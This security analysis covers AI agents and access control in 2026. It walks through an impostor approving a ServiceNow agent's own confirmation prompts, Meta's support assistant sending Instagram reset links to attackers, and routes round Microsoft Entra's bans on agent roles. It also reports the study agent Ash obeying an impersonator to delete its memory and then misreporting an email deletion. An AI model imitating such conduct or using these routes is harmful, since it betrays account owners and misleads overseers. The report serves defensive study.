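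AppOmni has a commercial interest in these findings. It advertises AgentGuard, its product for monitoring ServiceNow agents, in both articles. In the January article it also calls the flaw the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found to date, which is its own opinion. The flaw is well established, since ServiceNow fixed it, credited Costello and assigned the high score. The account of the agent's confirmation prompts comes from AppOmni's demonstration.

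### Two confirmations from the same impostor

The tool that created the administrator account was in supervised mode, so ServiceNow had already taken the main precaution that AppOmni recommended in November. The precaution worked as designed. The agent stopped for confirmation at the two points where a company would want an approval gate. It asked before creating the account, and once it had received confirmation and created the account, it asked again before assigning the admin role.

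Both answers came from the attacker. They arrived through the same connection as the original request, and ServiceNow attributed them to the same administrator because the attacker supplied the same email address. The agent had no other way to identify the user, so it treated the answers as the administrator's approval.

The attacker could not read the questions, because ServiceNow sent them to the preset address, as it did with the support staff's replies in the chatbot version. The attacker only had to know that a question would come, wait a few seconds and send a general go-ahead. The confirmation therefore did not show that anybody had seen what the agent was about to do, which a confirmation can usually show at a minimum.

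A confirmation prompt is useful when the user is honest and something has misled the agent. The prompt shows what the agent is about to do, so the user can notice if it differs from what they asked for. In the November test, the administrator wanted a ticket sorted, but the agent was about to copy confidential text. The requester is a good person to ask in this situation because nobody else knows what they intended.

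A confirmation prompt doesn't stop an attacker posing as a user, because the attacker is the one who answers it. Here the attacker wanted an administrator account and the agent was about to create one, so the attacker had no reason to object. Making the prompt clearer or adding more prompts would not have helped.

As an invented example, suppose one in every 1,000 requests for an administrator account comes from an impostor. If the agent confirms each request with whoever made it, every impostor says yes, and the rate of false accounts remains one in 1,000. The log appears to show two checks, but the second answer contains no new information about who is asking. If a second person reviews the requests instead and independently recognises nine out of ten impostors, the rate drops to one in 10,000.

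The requester and the approver were the same party, so there was no separation of duties. This would have been true even if the administrator had been genuine. A prompt in the requester's own chat can only show that whoever controls the conversation still wants the change. It cannot stop a dishonest administrator from creating an extra account, or a thief who finds an administrator's laptop unlocked.

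The problem also occurs outside ServiceNow. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) describes a case from another study in which an agent double-checked before a destructive reset. Both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who was not the agent's owner.

### Which repairs would have broken the chain

ServiceNow replaced the shared credential and removed the example agent that had the powerful tool. These changes broke the January attack chain at its beginning and end. AppOmni called them "point-in-time fixes" because a company could make the same mistakes in its own connections or agents.

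Costello rejected single sign-on, where employees sign in to everything through one central service, as a further remedy. It could keep the attacker from signing in to the new account, but an attacker who controls an administrator's agent could use the agent to change the sign-in arrangements, or to do the damage without ever signing in.

The table compares supervised mode with five other fixes. The January column covers someone posing as an administrator, and the November column covers a ticket that misleads an honest administrator's agent.

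| Repair | January | November |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised mode | No protection, because the impostor answers | Good protection if the administrator reads the prompt |
| Multifactor authentication at account linking | Stops the impostor before any agent starts | No protection, because the administrator is genuine |
| Separate approver | Works if the impostor cannot also pose as the approver | Works if the approver knows what the administrator asked for |
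| Narrower tool | Prevents the new administrator, but not the impersonation | Limits what the ticket can make the agent do |
| Removal of unused agents | Works if the company does not use the powerful agent | Works if the company does not use the powerful agent |
| Review of agents before deployment | Works only if it covers agents that came with the product | Works if the reviewer notices which agents can recruit each other |

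**Multifactor authentication at account linking** is the strongest defense against the January flaw. If ServiceNow had required a code from the administrator's phone before linking the sender to the administrator's account, the attacker would have remained an unknown outsider, unable to carry out the later steps. Costello says that requiring this by default would have stopped the attack at the impersonation stage.

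ServiceNow lets customers require multi-factor authentication for any connection, but changing the setting is not enough. The script that links the accounts must also contain the code that carries out the check. An administrator who changes only the setting could wrongly believe that the connection is safe. Costello also recommends authenticator apps over text messages, because attackers can take over phone numbers.

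The check also establishes only who was present when ServiceNow linked the accounts. If someone else takes over the conversation afterwards, a confirmation prompt will not detect the change unless the software checks the person's identity again.

**A separate approver** addresses the January problem more directly, because the impostor no longer answers the confirmation prompt. ServiceNow already offers this for agents that run as a step in an automated workflow. In ServiceNow's *Use an AI agent action*, the workflow's designer names a "support user" to review and authorise a supervised agent's work. The workflow waits until that person responds in a panel inside ServiceNow. The support user must have the rights to run the agent, but the designer has to make sure that person is not the requester.

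Requiring a second person's approval would not have been enough on its own in the January finding, because the attacker could pose as any user whose email address they knew, including the approver. If approvals had come through the same weak connection, the attacker could have sent the request as one administrator and approved it as another. The approver has to answer somewhere the attacker cannot reach, such as a session that requires its own sign-in and second factor.

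For the same reason, restricting approval to people with a powerful role is not enough. In Microsoft's SRE Agent, which looks after cloud services, only the agent's administrators can approve changes to the infrastructure. This rule stops junior employees from approving such changes, but it would not stop an attacker whom the system had already mistaken for an administrator.

An attacker can also fool a second person who reviews the request. In the chatbot version of the January flaw, the attacker's message would have gone to human support staff, who would have seen what appeared to be a known administrator's request for a contractor's account and might well have created it. To have a better chance of detecting the deception, an approver would have to contact the administrator another way, such as by phone, or at least question why the contractor needs the role.

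In the November case, a separate approver could be a worse check than the administrator. An approver who sees a proposal to update a ticket has no particular reason to refuse it unless they also see that the administrator had asked for the ticket to be categorised. A company worried about both threats could ask the requester whether the proposal matches their request, and a second person whether the change should happen.

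A narrower tool would have stopped the agent from creating the new administrator, without anyone having to judge a request. On ServiceNow's standard form for a record tool, the builder chooses one table and one operation, such as creating tickets. An agent with only that tool cannot write to the table of role assignments, no matter who asks or how they phrase it. The builder can also fix a value in advance instead of leaving it to the language model. A tool for contractors' accounts could have the role "invoice reader" built in, so that the model fills in only the name and the dates.

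A company can similarly narrow the agent's rights with ServiceNow's role filtering, which limits which of the user's roles an agent inherits. If the builder of the ticket-sorting agent leaves out the admin role, the agent does not receive that role even when an administrator starts the agent. Filtering would restrict an agent in both cases, but a company would have to apply it to every agent that the attacker might start or recruit.

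Neither restriction stops the attacker from posing as an administrator and using whatever other agents the company had. Costello told TechInformed that the more agents a company has built for powerful or sensitive actions, the more an attacker can do. An agent whose job is to assign many different roles also needs the tool for assigning them, so it still needs a human approval step.

Removing unused agents would have helped many companies in January 2026, because the powerful agent was an example that they may never have used, and it was dangerous simply by being active. ServiceNow's AI Control Tower, its product for managing AI systems, marks agents as dormant after more than 90 days without use. An unused agent that comes with a new installation can therefore go unmarked for 90 days, and an agent that the company uses every day is never marked.

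ServiceNow has since introduced a safer default that partly closes the gap. On newly activated systems, nobody can start an agent until an administrator has set rules for who may use it. Companies that upgrade an older system have to opt in. But the January attacker, who appeared to be an administrator, could still have used an agent whose rules allow administrators.

One remedy is to review agents before deployment, which AppOmni calls an agent approval process. AI Control Tower can require a designated person, called the AI steward, to approve an agent before a company deploys it. A good reviewer would question a tool that can create records in any table, and might also notice that two agents on the same team can recruit each other.

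This is a weak defence against the January chain. The agent came with the product, so a company that reviewed only what its own staff built would have missed it. The agent also worked without being deployed in a chat, so the attacker could use it without triggering the review that deployment was supposed to prompt. Even if a steward had rightly approved a well-designed agent for setting up contractors, an impostor could still have asked it for a contractor's account.

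AppOmni's November article also suggests monitoring that compares the task a user gave an agent with the tools the agent then used. An agent that starts by categorising a ticket and ends by assigning a role would stand out. Like supervised mode, this comparison would not have exposed the January attack, because the task was to create an administrator and the agent used the tool for creating records, which matched. Monitoring could still have caught the attack from the signs that Costello described to TechInformed, such as the unfamiliar network address, but perhaps only after the new administrator had signed in.

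## Grants made under another identity: cases from early 2026

Impersonation is especially harmful when the impersonated user can grant access, because that access can outlast the impersonation. In the ServiceNow attack of January 2026, the outsider needed an administrator's identity only for the length of a chat, but the administrator account created during the chat would have kept working afterward. Most controls on a grant depend on the requester's name, so if the name is wrong, they still run but check the wrong person.

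Suppose the company's support agent impersonates whoever it is working for, so only that person's identity is visible in the directory. A thief gets into the finance manager's chat account and asks the agent for a contractor's account that can change suppliers' bank details. The contractor doesn't exist, and the thief plans to use the account to redirect payments.

### How the controls fail

Some systems ask the requester to confirm a change. If the question goes to the manager's chat account, the thief answers it, as in the ServiceNow attack. If it goes to the manager's phone, it can be an excellent check, because the manager knows they never asked for a contractor.

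Other systems send the request to the manager's usual approver. The finance director sees a familiar name and a kind of request they have accepted many times, so they have little reason to look closely. If the system picks the approver based on the requester, the thief can choose the approver by choosing whom to impersonate. A thief who knows the company would pick a manager whose director accepts everything within a minute. The company can prevent this by picking the approver based on the role requested, so that every request to change bank details goes to the same few people.

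Software usually enforces separation of duties by checking that the requester and the approver have different accounts. A thief who can pose as both the manager and the director passes this check, as the ServiceNow attacker could have. An agent can pass it without any theft if it impersonates the manager to file a request and then the director to approve it. The software treats the two accounts as two people even though one program did both jobs.

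Other checks fail in similar ways. A company may forbid employees to request access for themselves, but if an employee gets the agent to ask in the manager's name, the software records a manager requesting access for somebody else. The search for forbidden combinations of roles also finds nothing, because the contractor's account is new and has no other roles. A dishonest employee who can already approve payments could use the second account to change where the payments go, and would then hold under two names the kind of duties that Clark and Wilson wanted to keep apart.

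The log then lists the manager as the account's creator. It doesn't show whether the manager or an impostor made the request, so investigators may suspect an innocent manager, and a guilty one can blame an impostor. Finding the thief's other grants is also hard. Suppose 40 grants this quarter carry the manager's name and the thief made three of them. Investigators might normally identify those three by network address, but if the agent carried out all 40 from the same data centre, the directory recorded the same address each time. They would have to match each grant to a conversation in the agent's chat records.

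Security tokens that identify both the agent and the manager would solve part of this problem by showing which grants went through the agent. However, they would still identify the manager as the user when the thief was typing.

Companies often limit how long a borrowed identity lasts, for example to 15 minutes, which limits how long the thief can give orders as the manager. The limit doesn't affect the contractor's account, which has its own password. Since an agent can create an account in seconds, cutting the limit from an hour to 15 minutes does little to prevent this kind of harm.

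Disabling the manager's account does not remove the contractor's account either. It is a natural first step when a company discovers the theft, and it stops the thief from making more requests in the manager's name. But the contractor keeps the same access because the contractor's role assignment does not depend on the manager's account.

Someone therefore has to find everything granted in the manager's name and decide what to keep. Deleting all 40 grants would also remove the 37 genuine ones. The three false accounts may have created more accounts, which would appear in the log under the false accounts' names, so the search has to continue from each of them. A cautious company could suspend all 40 grants, review them with the manager in person and restore those the manager recognises. The finance department might lose a day's work, but leaving the accounts active during the search would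 give the thief time to create more.

### Agents that run on their builder's credentials

An agent can also use the wrong person's authority when nobody has stolen anything. An employee who builds an agent has to connect it to the company's systems, and the quickest way is often to sign in with their own account. If the agent keeps using that connection, it has the builder's rights no matter who uses it. This does little harm while the builder is the only user, but once the builder shares the agent with the finance department, everyone there can use the builder's authority through it.

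Suppose an IT administrator built the support agent this way, and a junior clerk with no authority over accounts asks it to set up a contractor. The directory checks the administrator's rights and creates the account. This is Hardy's confused deputy again, except that the extra authority belongs to a particular person who needs it for other work. A company can limit an account made for the agent to creating contractors' accounts, but limiting the administrator's own account that far would stop them from doing their job. If a promotion gives the administrator a more powerful role, the clerk can immediately use that role through the agent.

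The controls fail here much as they do after a theft, but they do so on every request:

- A system that looks up the requester's approver sends the clerk's request to the administrator's boss in IT, who may have no idea whether finance needs a contractor.
- If an approver uses the agent to make a request, they can accept it themselves, because the software has recorded the administrator as the requester.
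- The directory's log attributes a whole department's grants to one administrator.
- When the administrator leaves, disabling their account breaks the agent but leaves the accounts it created. To keep the agent running, the company may be tempted to leave the administrator's account active, with nobody responsible for it.

A team can test for this before sharing an agent by having someone with no rights over accounts ask it to create one in a test directory. If the agent succeeds without anyone else's approval, it is using authority the tester lacks, and the team can look up whose it is.

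The agent's original security review may not catch the problem, because sharing an agent changes neither its tools nor its roles. A reviewer who looks only at those will see no difference. The review also has to cover who can talk to the agent.

### Meta's AI support assistant for Instagram

In spring 2026, outsiders used an AI support tool to take over thousands of Instagram accounts. In March, Meta (2026) had announced the worldwide release of an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram. Besides answering questions, the assistant could reset passwords and change profile and privacy settings. It could take these actions first on Facebook, with Instagram to follow. Meta had also begun offering the assistant to people who could not log in to either service, starting with some cases in the United States and Canada. These users are the hardest to identify because they cannot sign in to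 prove who they are.

A password reset usually includes a simple approval step. The company emails a link to the address it already has for the account, so only someone who can open that mailbox can use the link. The account's owner in effect approves the reset by clicking the link.

Meta's tool let the person asking for help supply an email address. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to the attorney general of Nebraska, explains that the system did not properly check whether this address matched the one on the account. It sent password reset links to addresses it should have refused. The attackers supplied addresses they controlled, so they could approve their own requests. They could then choose a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication.

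It is less clear whether the assistant also changed the email addresses registered to accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that, according to messages on Telegram, the assistant would add an address to an existing account during a reset. Meta's letter describes only links sent to the wrong address. This matters for the clean-up because an intruder whose address stayed on an account might be able to request another reset.

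The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected in total. They date the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, 44 days later. The hijacked accounts included the dormant Obama White House page and those of the beauty retailer Sephora and a senior US Space Force official, according to Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026).

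The total of 20,225 is probably a maximum, although this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* reported it as "at least" that many. Meta's letter to Nebraska lists 37 people there without two-factor authentication whose passwords someone had reset through the tool and whose accounts an outsider had probably entered. Meta calls 37 an upper bound because some of these people may have reset their own passwords. If Meta counted the same way elsewhere, the true total is somewhat below 20,225. That method also leaves out people whose passwords an outsider reset but whose accounts were protected by two-factor authentication.

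Meta and outside experts explained the failure differently. Experts told Reuters that the attack was a form of prompt injection. Meta wrote that the tool "functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in a separate part of the code. If Meta is right, the attack was not prompt injection, because the attackers asked the assistant for a service it was supposed to provide, and conventional software failed to check whether they were entitled to it. In that case, even a model that could not be tricked would have forwarded the request.

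Meta's explanation does not answer the criticism from Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift, who told Reuters that the model had "privileged actions without privileged access controls". Meta had given the assistant the power to start password resets, but the control meant to limit this power did not work. David C recommends deterministic safeguards outside the model. A check on the email address is a good example, and it is easy to test. One trial reset with an unregistered address would probably have exposed the bug before the attackers found it.

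The attack may have gone unnoticed for so long partly because each reset looked like a locked-out user getting back in with a link from the assistant. In its March announcement, Meta described another AI system that had stopped an account takeover by noticing a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile. An intruder using the support tool could leave the same signs, but a locked-out owner also changes the password, and may do so from a new phone. Monitoring is therefore a weaker safeguard for account recovery than checking the address.

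Meta disabled the tool the day it discovered the attack and separately invalidated the reset links already sent. Intruders who had already changed a password could still have access, so Meta required everyone using a potentially affected account to prove their identity again and told the owners to set new passwords. Before relaunching the tool, Meta planned to fix the check so that the system compares the email address with the account's existing information before starting any reset. It also began reviewing similar recovery tools on its other platforms.

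This case is the strongest evidence so far that an AI agent's power over credentials can cause large-scale harm, because attackers used it against real people. It involved personal accounts, though, and nobody assigned any roles. In a company's directory, the same bug could do more damage with far fewer resets, since one might be of an administrator's account.

False accounts are also harder to notice than hijacked ones, because an account created for an invented contractor has no owner who could be locked out and complain. Jane Wong, a security researcher and former Meta employee, saw that the password to a hijacked account had changed, and told Reuters that it took about five to ten minutes to get the account back.

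### A display name as proof of ownership

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an agent has to work out for itself who is in charge. The six agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging services, tools and a lasting memory. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and an owner who had set it up and controlled it. The agents talked to people on Discord, a chat service. They could run commands without restrictions and edit any file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions.

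Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in early 2026 using the agents and trying to break them, and found at least ten significant security breaches. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that serious failures were possible, which takes only one example, so the study cannot show how often they happen. The agents also had fewer safeguards than a careful company would use, and the software was at an early stage.

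In one test, a researcher asked an agent called Ash for sensitive information about other people. Ash refused and referred the researcher to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to Chris. Discord users can change their display names but not their user IDs. Ash compared the IDs, noticed that this was the same person as before and refused again.

The result was different in a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation. It inferred from the display name and the tone of the messages that it was talking to its owner. It then complied with orders to shut down, delete the files that held its memory and settings, and reassign administrative access.

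The researcher made this reassignment by getting new text added to the instructions that identify the agent's owner. The researcher did not take over Chris's account with the cloud provider, so Chris could presumably still have wiped the machine and started again. But the instructions largely determined whose orders the agent followed, and it could send email and run commands for that person. OpenClaw loads the agent's instruction files each time the model runs, so changes to those files outlast the conversation in which someone made them.

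Ash deferred heavily to its owner, Chris, which made his name useful to an impersonator. In another test, a researcher pressed Ash for over an hour to leave the Discord server, and Ash repeatedly agreed to go. When Chris himself told it to stay, it immediately reversed its decision.

Shapira and colleagues suggest adding the owner's permanent Discord ID to the agent's instructions so the agent can check it in every channel. This would help, since Ash had already used the ID correctly once. But it works only on Discord, while the agent also receives email, and it relies on the model to make the comparison every time. A company could instead have the software that delivers messages check the sender's ID and block privileged requests from anyone else before the model reads them.

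The failure is narrow evidence. It involved one agent, running on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, which accepted a display name as proof of identity, and a company's directory would not do that. But ServiceNow accepted an email address, and Meta's tool sent reset links to whatever address the requester gave. All three systems relied on information that the requester could choose.

In another test, two agents received a fraudulent email claiming that their owner's Discord account had been compromised. Both correctly concluded that the email was a trick, but they relied on that same Discord account to reach this conclusion. If an attacker had controlled the account, they could have used it to tell the agents that all was well. The second agent's agreement added little, because it had made the same mistake as the first. A company that uses one agent to check another's requests for access would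 have this problem whenever both verify the requester through the same channel.

An agent's report of its own actions is also unreliable evidence. After the destructive reset that Ash had double-checked with the wrong person, Ash reported that it had deleted a secret email. Chris checked the mailbox and found the email still there, because Ash had wiped only its local email setup. A company that wants to know whether an agent has removed a false contractor's account should therefore check the directory.

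## Barring agents from administrator roles in Microsoft Entra

An approval gate works only if the approver notices when something is wrong, which is hard when an attacker is impersonating a manager. The alternative is to block some grants no matter who requests or approves them. Kubernetes, for example, stops users from granting rights they lack. In Microsoft Entra, even an administrator cannot make an AI agent a Global Administrator.

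This ban is part of Entra Agent ID, a system of accounts for agents that Microsoft released for general use around the beginning of May 2026. Microsoft's stated reason is that many powerful rights in Entra "assume a human administrator with careful intent". An agent works quickly and at scale, so with the same rights it could do far-reaching damage, for example by deleting users or changing security settings.

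### Agent identities and their blueprints

An agent identity is an Entra account for one agent, with its own roles and permissions. Companies create agent identities from a blueprint, which is a template for a group of similar agents. A company that wants a support agent for each of its 12 offices could write one blueprint and create 12 agent identities from it.

An agent identity has no password or other credential. The blueprint holds the credentials for all of its agents. When an agent needs to sign in, its software uses the blueprint's credential to get a temporary token for that agent, then exchanges it for a second token for a particular service, such as the directory. Anyone who can add a credential to the blueprint can therefore act as any of its agents. One blueprint can have up to 250 agent identities in each company's directory, according to *Entra Agent ID* (2026), a series of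 articles from Datadog, which sells monitoring software.

Some agents need a mailbox or have to join Teams chats, which Microsoft allows only for users. For these agents, the company can add a second account, called an agent user, that resembles an employee's account but has no password.

Each agent identity must also have a sponsor, who knows what the agent is for and is responsible for it. Semperis, which sells security software for directories, distinguishes sponsors from owners, who have technical control and can change the agent's credentials. When a sponsor leaves the company, Entra can transfer the sponsorship to the sponsor's manager. An agent that runs on its builder's own account doesn't have this arrangement.

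### One consent for many agents

Agents can inherit permissions from their blueprint. The blueprint has to list the permission as inheritable, and an administrator has to consent to it for that blueprint in the company's directory. Entra then includes the permission in the tokens of every agent made from the blueprint. An administrator could, for example, consent once to let all of the 12 support agents read employees' profiles.

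This saves work, but the administrator is also consenting for agents that do not exist yet. Inherited permissions are also easy to miss in a review. When Compass Security, a security testing firm, looked up an agent identity in Entra, it could not see the permissions the agent had inherited. A reviewer therefore has to check which permissions the blueprint passes on and which ones an administrator has consented to.

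Compass also found that every blueprint could create new agent identities, even if nobody had visibly granted it that permission. Someone who stole a blueprint's credential could therefore create accounts that started with all the inherited permissions, without further approval.

The danger is greater when another company publishes the blueprint, because the publisher keeps the credentials. In one of Compass's demonstrations, an administrator consented to an outside blueprint. The publisher could then create an agent in the administrator's directory, and the agent inherited permission to change the company's applications. Datadog advises companies to treat permissions granted to such agents as granted to the publisher.

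Microsoft scheduled two changes for November 2026. Nair (2026), in *Microsoft Entra Agent ID Blueprint Registration To Prevent Unauthorized Agent Creation*, reports that under one of them, from 4 November, blueprints would no longer automatically receive permission to create agents. An administrator would have to grant it, so a person would again be involved, but only once per blueprint rather than once per account.

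The other change lets ordinary employees create blueprints unless an administrator turns the setting off, according to Topedia Blog's *Control who can create agent blueprints in Microsoft Entra* (2026). A new blueprint gives its agents no inherited permissions until an administrator consents to some. But if an administrator later gives the agents powerful permissions, an employee who owns the blueprint can use those permissions too.

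### What Microsoft blocks

Administrators cannot make an agent identity a Global Administrator, Privileged Role Administrator or User Administrator. They also cannot give it a custom role or add it to a group that can hold Entra roles, since either could be a way around the ban. Microsoft publishes a list of more than 80 roles that agents may hold, which includes Reports Reader but not Helpdesk Administrator.

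Programs can also get access through Microsoft Graph, the interface they use to read and change data in Microsoft's services. A Graph permission can be as powerful as a role, so Microsoft also blocks some of these permissions for agents, and an administrator cannot consent to them. Microsoft's examples are permissions to manage all applications, control roles, control all user accounts, and use the directory with a signed-in user's full access. During the preview, Microsoft published a longer list of about 60 entries, including permissions to invite outside users and change passwords.

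Under these rules, a support agent with its own agent identity should not be able to create the contractor's account at all.

Microsoft lists the roles that agents may have, so a new role is unavailable to them until Microsoft adds it. For Graph permissions, Microsoft instead lists the ones it blocks, so agents can be given any new permission until it joins that list. Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for denying access by default supports Microsoft's approach to roles, since a dangerous permission that Microsoft forgot to block might go unnoticed.

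The published list of roles has not always matched what Entra enforces. Compass could give agents the Security Reader role before Microsoft added it to the list.

### Powerful roles that agents may hold

Several of the permitted roles are powerful, although Microsoft describes them as lower-privileged, "such as a reader role". An Exchange Administrator runs the company's email and can give people access to other employees' mailboxes. Many services send password reset links by email, so someone who can read the finance manager's mail may be able to take over the manager's accounts elsewhere. Semperis puts Exchange Administrator, SharePoint Administrator and Billing Administrator in "Tier 0", the group of roles and systems that can lead to control of everything else.

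The list also includes Customer LockBox Access Approver. A company can require Microsoft support engineers to ask before viewing its data to solve a problem, and someone with this role approves or denies the request. An agent with the role could therefore give people access to confidential data without creating an account or assigning a role. Microsoft may consider this a limited risk because the requests come from its own engineers. But Entra doesn't block agents from this role, so a company that wants a human to approve access has to keep them out itself.

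AI Administrator may be the most surprising entry. According to Microsoft's *AI Admin RBAC updates*, a notice about changes in March 2026, its holders can consent for the whole company to permissions that applications and agents request, except Graph permissions that a program uses on its own behalf rather than for a user. Compass found that an AI Administrator could also add credentials to blueprints. An agent with this role could probably therefore take over other agents and use their permissions, although Compass did not test the role on an agent.

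Microsoft's documentation says that agent users cannot hold privileged administrator roles. Semperis tried to assign agent users each of the 32 roles that Microsoft marks as privileged, and succeeded with three. Two of them, Global Reader and Security Reader, are read-only, and the third is AI Administrator.

The ban also seems to cover only roles in the directory. Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, has separate roles for controlling a company's servers and databases, and Compass found no restrictions on giving these to agents. Compass could make an agent an Owner, a role that includes the right to assign Azure roles to others.

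### Compass's count of permissions

In June 2026, Compass published a test of Entra's ban on giving agents certain permissions. It tried to assign agents 1,041 permissions across 79 resources, which are services such as Graph that accept Entra's tokens. Entra blocked 97 and allowed 944. Compass judged six of the allowed Graph permissions dangerous.

Many of the 944 allowed permissions do little harm, and even a perfect ban would allow most of them. The share of permissions that Entra blocked, 9%, therefore doesn't measure how effective the ban is. The six dangerous permissions that Entra allowed matter much more, because an attacker might need only one.

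Several of the gaps that testers found were close substitutes for something that Microsoft had blocked:

| Blocked for agents | Still available when tested | Tester |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to manage all role assignments | Permission to schedule role assignments, which can start at once and never expire | Compass Security |
| Permission to create and change all applications | Permission to update all applications, including adding credentials | Compass Security |
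| Permissions to manage privileged access to the directory and to Azure | Permission to manage privileged access to groups | Compass Security |
| Role for managing groups | Windows 365 Administrator, which can manage security groups | Compass Security |
| Permission to change any user's sign-in methods | More specific permissions that also allow changing any user's credentials | Datadog |

Compass showed that an agent with the scheduling permission could make a user a Global Administrator, even though Entra barred the agent itself from that role. Compass started from the account of an employee who owned a blueprint, and one of the blueprint's agents had the permission. The employee could add a credential to the blueprint, act as the agent and make their own account a Global Administrator.

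There are probably more than six dangerous permissions, since Compass's software rates only about 80 permissions by risk and Datadog reported the gap involving users' credentials a month later. However, Compass tested which permissions an administrator could give an agent. An administrator still has to grant them, and the test did not measure how many companies have done so. Compass also spent only about two weeks on a product that was changing quickly, so Microsoft may have closed some of the gaps since.

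Gaps like this are hard to avoid because Microsoft built the new account types on existing ones. An agent identity is a special kind of service principal, the account that an application uses in a company's directory, and an agent user is a special kind of user. Semperis notes that Microsoft has to enforce each restriction separately in every part of the software that handles users. A part that treats an agent user like any other user may skip the restriction.

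### The role that manages agents

Microsoft also created a role called Agent ID Administrator for people who manage agent identities. The role was supposed to apply only to agents. Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* (2026) describes how someone with this role could take over other applications too.

A user with this role could become the owner of almost any application's service principal, add a credential to it and sign in as that application. Microsoft had allowed the role to change the owners of agent identities. Silverfort, a security company, thinks the permission also applied to ordinary service principals because agent identities are service principals too. In a demonstration, a test user with only this role took over an application that had the Global Administrator role.

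Silverfort reported the flaw on 1 March 2026. Microsoft confirmed it on 26 March and had fixed it everywhere by 9 April, before the general release of Agent ID. Few companies were using the role by then, but about 99% of the customer directories that Silverfort examined had at least one privileged service principal, a valuable target for an attacker. More than half of the directories used agent identities, and almost half of those had over 100.

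Entra's administration pages did not mark the role as privileged, although the documentation did. An administrator could easily have given the role to a junior colleague who looked after the company's chatbots. Microsoft told Silverfort that it would correct the pages.

The role is still powerful after the fix. Compass found that Agent ID Administrators, like AI Administrators and blueprint owners, could add credentials to blueprints and so act as any agent made from them. If one of a company's agents is an Exchange Administrator, everyone who can manage its blueprint can in effect run the company's email. A company should therefore choose its Agent ID Administrators as carefully as it chooses people for the most powerful role any of its agents holds. *Entra Agent IDs* (Bertram, 2026) also recommends separate blueprints for agents that need different levels of trust, which limits what one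 stolen credential can unlock.

### When a ban is better than an approval

For a role that no agent should ever have, a ban is safer than asking someone to approve each request. An approver who is tired, trusts the requester or misunderstands the role might grant it by mistake. A ban blocks every request, and a hidden instruction in a form cannot change it.

But the bans in Entra apply only when the agent uses its agent identity. A similar ban would not have stopped the ServiceNow attack of January 2026, because the agent acted as the administrator the attacker was impersonating.

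A ban also blocks good and bad requests alike. The support agent's job is to create contractors' accounts, but Entra does not allow it to have the User Administrator role, however carefully the company has built the agent. The company still needs the accounts, so its staff may look for another way to let the agent create them.

One way is to run the agent on an administrator's own account. SpecterOps' *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (2026) also describes this arrangement among Microsoft's agents. An agent can work this way even if it has an agent identity. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, now gives every new agent such an identity, according to KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID*. During the preview, though, Microsoft said that Copilot Studio's agents did not use these identities to sign in to their tools. A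 company therefore can't determine how many of its agents the ban covers by counting agent identities.

Staff could also register the agent as an ordinary application, which is how Entra represents older Copilot Studio agents. Silverfort's demonstration showed that ordinary applications can hold the roles that agent identities cannot.

Either workaround could leave the company worse off than it would be without the ban. The agent would have an administrator's full rights, even though it only needs permission to create contractors' accounts. The directory would also no longer show that the account belongs to an agent, so a reviewer looking for agents with too much access would miss it.

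It is safer to let the agent only draft the account and have a separate program create it after approval. That program needs the right to create users, but it does not read forms or follow instructions in them. If it creates whatever the agent sends without checking for approval, it becomes a confused deputy, and the agent can create accounts through it despite the ban.

People are less likely to work around a ban if asking for permission is easy. Entra lets administrators bundle permissions, roles and group memberships into an access package, and decide who may request it, who must approve it and how long the access lasts. According to Semperis, an agent or its sponsor can request a package. A package cannot grant a blocked role, but it can give an agent temporary access to permitted ones. During the preview, Microsoft's usual process for asking an administrator to consent did not work properly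 for agents, so users had to contact an administrator themselves.

Microsoft also uses approvals for its own agents. In December 2026 it described an agent, still in preview, that looks for gaps in a company's sign-in rules and recommends new rules. An administrator reviews each recommendation before Microsoft's software creates the rule, which at first only reports what it would have blocked.

A company can combine the two methods for the contractor's account. The program that creates accounts could reject any draft that includes an administrator role, before an approver sees it. The approver would then decide whether the contractor should be able to read invoices for three months, and could not create a Global Administrator by approving a draft carelessly.

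## From impersonation to delegation: standards and official guidance in 2026

Entra's ban on administrator roles applies only when an agent signs in with its own identity. If the support agent signs in as the finance manager, Entra applies the manager's limits instead. An approval gate also has to receive both identities to treat the agent's requests differently from the manager's. A standard for sending both has existed since 2020, and in 2026 standards groups and government agencies were working out how to apply it to AI agents.

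### Two names in one token

OAuth is a common standard for letting one program use another without handing over a password. An authorization server checks who is asking and issues a token, which the program then presents to the service it wants to use. RFC 8693, by Jones and colleagues, adds a way to exchange one token for another. In the contractor's case, the exchange could work like this:

1. The finance manager signs in to the company's chat, and the agent receives a token that identifies the manager. This is the subject token, which represents the party the agent is working for.
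2. The agent has another token that identifies the agent itself. This is the actor token.
3. The agent sends both tokens to the authorization server and names the service it wants to use, in this case the company's approval service.
4. The server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for this manager.
5. The server issues a new token. It names the manager as the subject and has an extra field, "act", that names the agent as the actor.

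The subject token can help with the fourth step by including a "may_act" field, which names a party allowed to act for the manager. If that field names only the support agent, the server can reject any other agent that presents the manager's token.

If the agent sends no actor token, the result can only be impersonation. Sending one does not guarantee delegation, because Jones and colleagues let the authorization server decide whether to put both names in the new token. A company that wants both names therefore has to configure its server to include them.

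The two kinds of token might look like this for the contractor's account:

| Field | Impersonation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject ("sub") | Finance manager | Finance manager |
| Actor ("act") | None | Support agent |
| Intended recipient ("aud") | Approval service | Approval service |
| Permitted use ("scope") | Request a contractor's account | Request a contractor's account |
| Expiry ("exp") | In five minutes | In five minutes |

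### What the approval service can check

With either token, the approval service can confirm that the company's server issued it, that it has not expired and that it is meant for this service. It can look up whether the manager may request the "invoice reader" role. It can also block the manager's account from approving the manager's own request.

With the delegation token, the service can also reject agents that should not be requesting accounts and show the approver that a program wrote the request. It can require a person's approval for everything an agent requests, even if the manager could make the same change alone.

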